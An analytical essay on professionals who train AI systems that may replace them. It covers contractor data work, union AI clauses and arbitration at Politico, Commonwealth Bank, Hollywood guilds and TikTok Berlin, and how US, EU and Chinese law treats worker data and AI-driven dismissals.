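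The evidence that AI caused the job loss varies from case to case. Chris, who drafted episodes of an unscripted television show, lost that work in late 2024 and later learned that the company was using ChatGPT to do it. Ernest tutored online until his company replaced him with a chatbot. Lindsay lost 85% of her illustration work in a year and believes AI was the reason, which is plausible but harder to check. Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist laid off in 2024, but newsrooms were cutting staff long before ChatGPT. Reporters writing about people who train their replacements will also look for people like Chris, and find fewer like Brown.

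The intermediaries are in the best position to count laid-off professionals, because they hold every applicant's CV and many of them conduct the interviews. Asking applicants why their last job ended would help, though many people don't know the answer.

In the strongest cases, professionals lost work to AI before they were hired to train it. Katya and Chris had already lost theirs to ChatGPT when Mercor recruited them, so the model that replaced them had been trained on other people's writing and ratings.

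### Is it fair work?

This market offers contractors considerable advantages. They know they are training AI, they can turn down projects, and the best-paid earn more than many employers would offer them. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes workers who see the work as a way to stay relevant as automation spreads. Even a critical union report, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, notes that data workers value flexible and accessible work.

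Consent counts for less when someone has no other income, as with Katya, who signed immediately because she had to find somewhere to live. Secrecy also keeps pay down. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they are worth as long as they can't prove what they have done. Unpaid work after the timer runs out and pay below a state's minimum wage are hard to defend as fair. Better contracts could fix these problems without ending this kind of work.

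Paying the trainers more would not compensate the people who would otherwise have done the work the AI is learning. Axios reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to teach its models Wall Street's entry-level work. The graduates who would have started in those jobs get nothing and have no say. Likewise, AI trained with the property lawyer's rubric competes first with junior lawyers, who would have learned the trade by drafting such letters.

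The lawyer's refusal would do little for them. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, so somebody else would take the lawyer's place within days, and she would lose the money without delaying anything. A contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers while rating models told Cox that hundreds of other people were rating the same prompts, and wasn't sure it made any difference. This is a sound defence of individuals who take the work, but it is weaker for people with rare expertise. Mercor has advertised for a doctor who knows primary care in Rwanda, and if the few qualified candidates refused, the developer would have to wait or do without.

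Each worker changes almost nothing alone, but that doesn't justify the market as a whole, because 30,000 of them together supply the data. How much their work speeds up automation is unknown. Mercor describes human expertise, rather than computing power, as the bottleneck, but it sells that expertise. Developers have other ways to improve their models, and better general models may need fewer rubrics. Still, developers would be unlikely to spend billions on this data if it made no difference.

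MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that whole professions risk a race to the bottom in which each person sells before someone else can undercut them, an externality also found in Cullen and colleagues' model. He suggested union-like organisations that own the data collectively. These contractors would struggle to build one because they work alone in different places and are not allowed to discuss their projects. When Lindsay's group joined the $16 project, they could no longer send each other private messages.

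## Union contracts, strikes and arbitration

Unlike Lindsay and the other contractors, employees with a union can bargain collectively, strike, and bring a claim if the employer breaks their agreement. Since 2023, unions of screenwriters, actors, journalists, bank staff and content moderators have pressed employers for advance notice of new AI systems, limits on replacing people, consent and payment for training AI on members' work, and severance or retraining for people who lose their jobs. Employers agree to notice most readily because it requires little of them.

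### Notice and consultation

In 2024, the PEN Guild, the union for journalists at the American political news company Politico, ratified a contract with one of the media industry's first enforceable AI clauses. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

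Politico then launched two AI products without giving notice. Live Summaries produced coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, which appeared near the top of the homepage. Report-Builder gave paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' articles. No editor checked either product's output, and both made mistakes.

Politico's union filed grievances in August 2024 and later took the dispute to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides instead of a court. In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's rules on notice, bargaining and human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match "the hallmarks of human output". After months of talks about a remedy, Politico agreed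 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive its AI summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The union is the source of both accounts and of the findings that Ponsford (2025) reported in the trade press, in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. But Politico agreed to close both products, which suggests that the union did not exaggerate its win. The journalists also showed that they could enforce the clause. The union reported no payment for the articles that Report-Builder drew on, and it did not claim that anyone had lost a job because of either tool.

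The union waited 15 months for a ruling on a clause meant to give it 60 days' notice, and Report-Builder apparently stayed available until the settlement. The clause also gives the union no veto. Politico could have given notice, bargained, assigned an editor and launched both products a few months later. It could still do that with a current model, which would make fewer of the mistakes the arbitrator criticized.

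A clause like Politico's also takes effect too late to influence training, because the company's duty starts only when it plans to introduce a tool. By then the tool may already contain what the staff know. To protect the staff's bargaining position, a clause would have to apply when the company starts collecting work data.

The agreement at Cbus, an Australian pension fund, similarly requires the fund to consult staff about changes that result from AI. It also defines AI and adds five days of consultation when AI affects someone's role. The Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard* describes these terms as the first of their kind at an Australian finance employer. Five extra days gives staff little time to find out what a system can do and negotiate over it.

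The Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union, also represents telephone and call-centre staff. Its 1980 contract with AT&T provided for six months' warning of major technological changes and joint committees to discuss them. That notice period suited equipment that took months to install, but a call centre can now get a new AI model overnight through an update to software it already uses. The union and the employer could easily disagree about whether such an update counts as a major change.

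### Limits on replacing people

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Staff told their union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

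In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told the trade publication HRD that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs "were not redundant" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It apologised and let the 45 workers choose between staying and leaving with a payment. The union and the bank therefore agree that the jobs were still needed, which is unusual in these disputes. But because the bank reversed the cuts while the case was still open, with another hearing due on 25 August, other workers got no ruling to rely on.

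One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, 63, who had worked at the bank for 25 years. She had spent the last few years writing scripts for its messaging system and testing the answers of its chatbot, Bumblebee. She told her union she had been excited about the chatbot because she expected it to take over menial tasks. She and her colleagues had worried about the bank moving their jobs overseas, not about AI. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that she expected the bank to give her another post when the work was finished.

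SBS describes Bumblebee as the chatbot that later took her job, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that she trained it. The bank justified the cuts by pointing to a voice bot, which answers phone calls, while she had worked on a system that answers written messages. The bank also admitted within weeks that it still needed the 45 jobs. It seems she lost hers because the bank overestimated what its software could do.

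After the reversal, the bank offered her a different role and she took redundancy, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Workers call for more involvement in AI adoption*. At the bank's annual meeting in October 2025, she told executives that some of the others had not got the same jobs back either. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake." The union had won 45 people their jobs back or a choice about leaving them, but no rule about who may train a chatbot or what happens to those workers afterwards.

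The union would also have had a much weaker case if calls really had fallen, as the bank claimed. The bank cut another 300 jobs in February 2026 (Raphael, 2026, *Jobs Bloodbath*), and iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* describes a further round. Its rival National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 people, about 6% of its workforce, in less than a year. Not all of these cuts are due to AI, but they show that one reversal did little to slow job losses in the industry.

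A union can protect jobs more directly by setting a minimum number of people an employer must hire. The American screenwriters' contract does this for some television series on streaming and pay channels. While a series is in production, the studio must employ the head writer and at least two other writers, normally for 20 weeks each. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) extends the rule from January 2027 to series whose scriptwriting overlaps with production by up to three weeks. The clause doesn't mention AI, but the studio must still pay at least three writers however good the software gets, and the guild can check by counting them. The rule doesn't require studios to order series, though, and the guild says the industry is contracting.

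The 2026 film and television contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, covers "synthetics", AI-made figures that look like human performers but not like any identifiable person. Tilly Norwood is the best-known example. In the contract, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that it adds something a digital replica of a real actor could not, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

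"Do not intend" is weak wording, and an arbitrator will probably have to decide how much value counts as significant. But the penalty is stronger than it first appears, because damages can exceed what a human would have earned in the role. If they were capped at that amount, breaking the rule would cost a producer no more than hiring an actor, even if the producer were caught, and would save the whole salary otherwise.

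### Consent and payment for training

American screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The studios said it was too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026. The writers won some limits on AI in script writing and a meeting with each studio at least twice a year, but no control over AI training. Fortune (2023) reported that studios could still train AI on scripts they owned, and that the two sides left the courts to decide whether this was lawful.

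Their 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, adds a requirement that studios notify the guild in writing when they license scripts for AI training and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The rule applies only if the studio is paid and the buyer is an unaffiliated company training a commercial system that the public can use to create new material. A studio that trains a private system on its own scripts does not have to notify the guild under this rule, though the guild can ask about it at the regular meetings. This is the situation most like the claims handler's, in which an employer uses its staff's work to build software for itself.

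The Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* guide overstates what the clause requires. It tells members that studios must give written notice, "including any remuneration for writers". The contract only makes remuneration a subject for the meeting, so a studio could attend, offer nothing and still comply. The guild could take a studio to arbitration for failing to give notice, but it would first have to learn that the licence existed.

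The Writers Guild of America put health insurance ahead of AI in its 2026 contract. The guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) projects at least $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Members approved the deal 90% to 10%. This priority seems reasonable, since the fund was in trouble and nobody knows what a script is worth as training data.

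SAG-AFTRA accepted the same notice rule for filmed performances, and more than 91% of voting members approved the deal, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The actors have much firmer rights when AI imitates a particular person. Their 2025 contract with advertisers also requires a performer's consent before anyone trains AI on their data, as SAG-AFTRA announced. These are some of the terms that now apply to writers and actors:

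| What the company does | Does it need consent? | What it must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a private system on scripts it owns | The contract sets no rule | Nothing |
| Licenses scripts or performances to an outside AI company | No, but it must notify the union | Whatever the two sides agree, if anything |
| Uses a digital replica of an actor in an advertisement | Yes | 1.5 times the session fee, plus other fees |
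| Uses a replica in a film that the actor had already made of herself | Yes | At least the daily minimum, plus repeat fees where a live performance would earn them |
| Uses an invented AI performer in an advertisement | There is nobody to ask | Contributions to the union's pension and health funds |

Actors get better terms for replicas than writers get for scripts because a company that wants a particular actor's face can get it only from that actor. A script is one of thousands the company could use, and the studio usually owns it. Most office workers are in the same position as writers, including support agents, whose chats the company already stores.

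The actors' consent rule for training data is harder to enforce than their rule on replicas. An actor can recognize her own face in an advertisement, but she could not tell from it whether the advertiser had trained a model on her recordings along with thousands of others.

The term in the last row of the table is the most original. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains that advertisers may generally use invented performers as long as saving money is not their main reason, but must still pay into the funds. The payment works like a tax on replacing actors. It also means nobody has to work out how much each actor's performances contributed to the AI, a problem that any union selling its members' data would face.

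However, the money may not reach the people who need it most. Union members usually have to earn a minimum amount to qualify for their health plan. The writers' plan, for example, will require $53,773 a year from July 2027. If the actors' plan works similarly, an actor who loses most of her work to invented performers could also lose the insurance that the fees for those performers help pay for.

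The actors' 2026 contract also bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the replica requires her consent and she could have refused the work. Without that rule, studios could have kept filming with replicas of striking performers. Workers who sell their data jointly also need to be able to withdraw it when talks fail. If a bank's call-centre staff strike, for example, its chatbot will go on using their scripts. Of the agreements described here, only the actors' comes close to letting workers withdraw their data, and only for replicas.

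### Severance and retraining

TikTok's moderators in Berlin asked to be paid after the AI training was over. In the summer of 2025, the company decided to close its Trust and Safety department there, which moderated videos for German-speaking users, and cut part of its live-stream team. The union ver.di estimated that about 150 jobs were affected, while *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) gives a figure of around 160, out of 400 in the city. TikTok planned to hand the work to AI and outside contractors, citing greater efficiency.

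The moderators wanted severance of three years' pay and an extra twelve months' notice. Their slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*. TikTok refused to negotiate. On 23 July they held a one-day strike, which Heise's *Berlin* described as the first by employees of a social network in Germany, and more strikes followed. Lomax (2025) reported in *Germany's TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation* that they were on strike for four days in late September and that the company was still refusing to talk. After two months, the strikes had brought publicity but no agreement. Many of those affected had taken their cases to the Berlin labour court.

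The moderators' claim that they trained the software is plausible, because each decision to remove a video or leave it up produces a labelled example of the kind developers use for training. But *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the union described the models as Chinese and trained by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the training data came from Berlin.

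It is more doubtful that the software can do the moderators' work, since TikTok would hardly have needed contractors if AI could have handled everything. In its strike statement, published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), Ver.di argued that working conditions at those contractors were significantly worse. Some of the moderators may therefore have lost their jobs to cheaper workers, as Disney's IT staff did.

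A strike puts pressure on an employer that needs the work, but TikTok was closing the moderators' department. Oracle's former staff, who had no union, made their demands at a similarly late stage. The moderators' demand for three years' severance was ambitious. At the claims handler's 6,000 a month, it would come to 216,000, while her refusal to help would have cost the insurer only 48,000. If the software had already learned from the moderators, they could not threaten TikTok with even that costly a delay. Their demand makes more sense as a claim to a share of the software's value. That claim may be fair, but TikTok had no need to grant it unless a court or bad publicity forced it to.

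A promise of retraining costs an employer less than severance and is harder to enforce. After the Commonwealth Bank dispute, the Finance Sector Union asked the Australian government to guarantee workers paid time to retrain and better help in finding new jobs, according to its *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*. Sullivan told the union that there also had to be "other roles for people to move into". On the day it cut 300 jobs, the bank announced an A$90 million programme to prepare its workforce for AI. An employer can run a good course and still have no job for anyone who completes it, so a union would do better to negotiate for the job and let the employer decide how to train people for it.

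### The employers' case

Employers object that such clauses delay improvements that customers want. Defending the voice bot, a Commonwealth Bank spokesman argued that AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). If a bot can answer a simple question in seconds, each month of negotiation keeps customers waiting in a queue for the same answer.

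How much this matters depends on the clause. The insurer in the earlier example would save 4,000 a month by replacing its claims handler, so 60 days' notice would cost it about 8,000, less than half the smallest payment she would accept for her help. A rule that lets a union negotiate for as long as it likes could cost far more, particularly when a new model may arrive before talks about the last one finish. A staffing minimum costs the most, because it makes the employer pay for people even if it no longer needs them.

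Consultation can also save an employer from a mistake. The Commonwealth Bank's staff knew that calls were rising, and if the bank had seriously consulted them in June, it would not have had to apologise in August. Politico's journalists could have pointed out the errors in Report-Builder before subscribers saw them. These cases are a good argument for asking staff what they know about the work, but a less persuasive one for giving them a veto, since staff also have a reason to find fault with software that threatens their jobs.

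The objection that strict rules push work elsewhere is harder to answer, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a bank agrees not to train AI on its call-centre staff, it can hire a contractor abroad whose staff have no such protection and train the system on their calls. The Commonwealth Bank already has about 6,800 employees in India, compared with 37,000 in Australia, and O'Malley defended this to shareholders by saying that customers now expect service around the clock. Similarly, an advertiser that has not signed the actors' contract can use an invented performer without making pension contributions.

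TikTok's case weakens the argument that union contracts push employers to outsource, because the company moved work to contractors without having a union contract. Employers want cheaper labour anyway, but a clause that raises the cost of local staff gives them one more reason to look for it. Hollywood's unions limit the problem by negotiating one agreement with all the big studios, so that no studio gains an advantage by training on scripts more freely. Bank staff and journalists mostly bargain with one employer at a time, which leaves their employers more exposed to competitors with no union.

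### How many knowledge workers have a union

Few knowledge workers can use any of these clauses. Only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. Another 41% said they would join one if they could. Journalism is still more unionised than most office work. Official surveys in recent years have put union membership at 1% to 2% in American finance and in professional and technical services.

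Belonging to a union doesn't guarantee a contract, as TikTok's moderators found, and the groups that do have contracts can be small. The PEN Guild represented more than 270 journalists when it announced in December 2025 that it had won an arbitration over two AI tools, and more than 225 when it announced the remedy in 2026. The union did not explain the difference, which could be due to layoffs, unfilled vacancies or a change in how it counts.

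AI has given people new reasons to organise. Meta's British staff began their union drive during the protests over its recording programme, and the NewsGuild has launched a national campaign over AI in newsrooms. There is no good evidence yet that union membership among knowledge workers grew in 2026, and the American government usually publishes its annual count early in the following year. Organising may be getting harder in the United States, because the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, was already short of money before President Trump's shake-ups.

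## What the law gives workers whose knowledge is used

An employee without a union contract has only the rights everyone has by law. These rights differ greatly between the United States, the European Union and China, and lawmakers wrote most of them before anyone could train software on a person's working habits.

### Who owns the work and the know-how

Under American copyright law, what an employee writes as part of her job is a "work made for hire", and her employer is treated as its author. The claims handler's six pages of exceptions therefore belonged to the insurer as soon as she wrote them. In Germany only a human can be an author, so she would remain the author and the insurer would get the right to use the pages in its business. A Chinese employee normally keeps the copyright too, and her employer has priority in using the work, although employers hold most of the rights in software,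 maps and technical drawings. An insurer in either country could probably still turn the pages into an agent skill for its own claims office, but it would have a weaker legal basis for selling them to an AI developer.

Copyright covers only the wording, so anyone who has read the pages can restate the rule about leaks behind tiles and use it. A company can protect the know-how itself through trade secrecy, which covers information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The insurer's formula for estimating repair costs might qualify, but the handler's skill at spotting suspicious estimates would not, because it is part of her general skill, which she can take to her next job. The EU's trade secrets directive of 2016 protects employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment".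 Under the main American statute, a judge can't keep someone out of a new job merely because of what she knows.

The skill stays with the worker, but that protects only her freedom to use it. It gives her no property right to stop the insurer from using a copy, which matters more now that the copy can be a model trained on her corrections.

### Recording work and training AI on it

An American employer can record almost anything its staff do on its computers. Federal wiretapping law has exceptions for consent and for the company that provides the system, and employers usually get that consent through a paragraph in the staff handbook. Some states, including New York, require written notice of monitoring. California's privacy law, which has covered employees since 2023, requires larger companies to tell staff what they collect and why.

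The bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines tested how freely a company can reuse its workers' records. Spirit shut down in May 2026 and agreed to sell its former employees' data to Google for $10 million. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, which Google intends to use to train AI models. The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed to remove identifying details, have the result checked by an independent assessor chosen with the union, and not try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November.

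These terms protect the employees' privacy, which is what the union was fighting for. They don't stop Google from learning how an airline's staff sort out a cancelled flight or a quarrel with a supplier, which is presumably what it is paying for. Google is paying at most 1.7 cents a message, and the money goes to the bankrupt airline, not to the people who wrote the messages. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* that it warned the court that if companies can sell such data, "employers will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible".

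California passed several workplace AI laws in September. They ban employers from using biometric data to predict a worker's emotional state and from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, according to Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026) reports that they also limit surveillance in restrooms and the collection of neural data. None of these provisions would stop an insurer from training software on a claims handler's emails.

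The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the opposite position. An employer needs a legal basis for handling personal data and has to state its purpose when it collects the data, and any later purpose has to be compatible with the first. An insurer that recorded calls to settle disputes with customers would have to justify using them to train a model. Consent is a weak basis because it has to be freely given, and an employee can seldom say no to her boss without worrying. German law accepts that an employee's consent is more likely to be voluntary if she gains something by it, so paying her for the recordings might make their use lawful as well as fairer. Most employers would instead argue that they have a "legitimate interest" in the training, which they must weigh against the interests of their staff.

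Recording of the kind Meta carried out would face a legal obstacle in Germany. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled for a web developer whose employer had installed software that logged every keystroke and took regular screenshots, then used the logs to dismiss him for private use of the computer. The court refused to consider the logs because the company had no concrete suspicion against him when it started recording. That case concerned discipline, and an employer collecting training data could argue that it isn't watching anyone in particular, but it would still be making the same kind of recordings.

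Individual remedies are small, however. A German company testing a cloud system copied more staff data into it than it had agreed with its works council, including salaries and home addresses. One employee sued for €3,000, and in 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200.

The GDPR also covers only information about identifiable people. If the insurer reduces the handler's emails to a rule such as "pay when nobody living there could have seen the leak", nothing in the rule identifies her, so she has no data rights in it. European law can therefore prevent a recording more easily than it can get the worker a share of what the company learned from it.

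China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires consent for many uses of personal data, but it exempts those an employer needs to manage staff under properly adopted workplace rules. Training a replica of a departed employee would be hard to fit into that exemption, but the gaming company in Shandong had its former employee's agreement. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that Wang Tianyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks such replicas raise basic questions about who counts as a party to an employment relationship and how far personality rights extend.

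### Whether the employer must consult

German employees can elect a works council, a body separate from any union, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

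Unlike Politico's clause, this right gives staff a say before the recording starts. A tool that labels call transcripts by how well each agent performed plainly monitors performance. But the right depends on whether a system monitors staff, not on how it might affect their jobs. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. An employer that built a claims assistant from old documents with the names removed might only have to inform the works council and discuss the plan with it.

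The council can negotiate again if the employer later closes a department. In companies with more than 20 employees, it can usually insist on a social plan, which sets severance and other help, and the conciliation board can impose one. Oracle's former staff could only ask for such help. But fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council.

American employers have a comparable duty only where there is a union. Unionized employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that this includes hidden cameras at work. But in 1981 the Supreme Court held that a company could close part of its business for economic reasons without negotiating the closure, though it had to negotiate the effects, such as severance. Replacing a claims team with software while continuing to sell insurance falls somewhere between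 changing working conditions and closing part of the business, which is one reason unions want explicit clauses about AI.

Chinese employers must discuss rules that directly affect staff with them or their representatives. In practice the employer usually has the last word.

### Dismissal because of AI

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs at companies with at least 100 employees. It doesn't cover someone laid off alone, like the claims handler.

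Some states have passed laws requiring employers to disclose whether AI caused layoffs. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October. California's SB 951 will apply from July 2027, and the state will publish a quarterly summary, according to Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler, explains that SB 951 doesn't change which companies must give notice, how much notice they must give, or the penalties.

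New York's experience is a bad sign for these laws. Since 2025 the state's layoff notice form has asked whether a layoff is related to AI, and no employer's notice cited AI in the first year. Over the first eleven months of 2026, American employers publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 21% of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella quotes. The two counts cover different places and periods, but it's hard to believe that none of those cuts were in New York. Employers can impress investors by crediting AI, but they gain nothing by telling the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Somebody will need to check these notices if they are to show how many people AI replaced.

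Chinese tribunals have gone much further. In the case Beijing officials published in December 2025, a man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, abolished his department and dismissed him at the end of that year. The employer relied on article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal when a "significant change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one.

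Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains why the arbitrators rejected this. The change has to be one that the employer could neither foresee nor control. *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除*, a Chinese news report on the case from Huanqiu, gives examples such as natural disasters and new laws or policies that force a company to move or halt production. A company chooses to adopt AI to stay competitive, so dismissing Liu shifted an ordinary business risk onto him. The employer also failed to show that it had tried to agree on a different job with him. Two courts upheld the result.

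The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a similar case on 28 April 2026. A man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out illegal or private content to keep the answers accurate. When language models took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan, about a year's salary. Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration, and the company then lost in two courts.

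In an article quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the court said that the company's grounds for dismissing Zhou "did not fall under negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The court also found that another job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), it added that companies can't unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress. Zhou's checking may well have improved the models that took over his job, but the court decided the case on dismissal law alone.

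Neither man asked for his job back. Chinese severance is a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. For Liu's fifteen and a half years, that means roughly 31 months' pay instead of 15 or 16, unless he earned enough for a legal cap to apply. The rulings make replacing people more expensive without forbidding it. A company can also pay an employee to agree to leave, or use article 41, which allows mass redundancies after "major technological innovation" if the company still has too many people after changing their contracts. Other Chinese courts aren't strictly bound by these decisions, although officials publish such "typical cases" to guide them. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, connects workers' continuing anxiety about their jobs to a weak economy and to leaders pushing companies to adopt AI.

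German courts draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because automation is the employer's own business decision, they hardly review it. They do examine whether the job has really gone, whether the worker could fill another vacant post, perhaps after retraining, and whether the employer chose the right person to dismiss. The employer must compare colleagues by length of service, age, dependants and disability, so after fourteen years the claims handler would probably be among the last to go. She would also get five months' notice. A court like the one in Hamburg could still uphold her dismissal if the insurer had automated the whole office.

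### Training a successor, and what an employee can refuse

No federal law requires American employers to pay severance, so they can generally make it conditional on training a successor, as Disney did. They can't do the same with wages already earned. In China, Article 50 of the Labour Contract Law requires a departing employee to hand over her work as agreed, and her employer pays statutory severance when the handover is complete. Handing over files and open cases clearly counts. Spending three months correcting an AI's drafts seems to go well beyond a handover, but an employer could try to describe it as one. In Germany, handing over work during the notice period is normally part of the job, and an employer may offer a completion bonus on top.

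In the United States, an employer can fire a worker for refusing to train her replacement. She has some protection if the training would break the law, for example by disclosing customers' medical records. Federal labour law also protects most employees who protest together, even if they have no union, which would cover a petition like the one at Meta. Employees who keep working but jointly refuse one task have much less protection, because the labour board treats that as a partial strike and the employer can dismiss them.

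A German employee can refuse to use a monitoring tool that her employer introduced without the works council's agreement. But if she has misjudged the law, she could face a warning and eventually dismissal.

### Owning one's expertise

In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policies, one of which is to discourage what they call expertise theft. They object to firms training AI on their own employees' expert performance, after which the expert becomes expendable. They compare the present situation to the Napster era, when people copied music faster than the law could respond. To close the gap that ownership law leaves, they propose a legal framework that supports "workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output". They argue that it would give workers control over how others use their expertise and preserve the incentive to acquire it. They don't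 claim that all AI training is theft, and they leave open who would hold the right, who would pay and how anyone would enforce it.

A right like this is hard to define. A patent describes an invention in writing, but the handler couldn't describe much of her expertise well enough to register it. Some of that expertise also came from the insurer, which paid for her training and sent her the claims. The law could avoid the problem by attaching the right to the recordings and corrections instead of to the skill. Performers already have a similar right, which lets them stop people from selling a recording of their concert but not from learning to play the piece.

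If only training software on records of the handler's work triggered the right, people could go on teaching each other, which would also deal with most of the worry about colleagues. The handler learned her job from older handlers, and nobody would want her to need a licence for that. The distinction would be less clear for written procedures, because a new employee and an AI agent can follow the same six pages.

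Pricing is harder, though German law deals with a related problem. Under its Employee Inventions Act, an employer can claim a patentable invention that an employee makes at work but has to pay for it, and the employee cannot give up that right in advance through an employment contract. Suppose an invention brings in €5 million and a licence for it would cost 2% of that, or €100,000. The inventor gets a fraction of the €100,000, which is smaller if inventing was part of the job. At 15%, the payment is €15,000. The method works because companies license patents to each other, which gives a market price to start from, and because one or two people usually made the invention. The handler's corrections have no such market, and she would share the system's value with everyone else whose records went into it.

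The German ban on signing the right away is worth copying. Without it, American employers would probably add a clause to every contract transferring the right to them on the first day of work, as many do with inventions. Workers would also do better if they licensed their records jointly, as Cullen and colleagues' model implies. American antitrust law makes this harder for expert contractors, because independent businesses that agree on a price may be violating it.

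### Bills pending in late 2026

The bill closest to this question is Washington state's Worker Data Privacy Act, which would restrict companies from selling or transferring their workers' data as AI training material. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, writes that it would prohibit even sales like Spirit's, in which the buyer promises to remove people's identities, and describes the effort as aimed at the training of companies' own models as well as outside ones. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that employers can now treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". A ban is simpler to enforce than a price, and it would cover people without a union. It would also rule out deals that suit both sides, such as a paid agreement to build a system that outperforms the staff working alone.

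New Jersey's FAIR Act is broader. The campaign for it, FAIR Act NJ, promises workers limits on AI surveillance outside working hours and a voice in how AI affects their jobs. In New York, both houses passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

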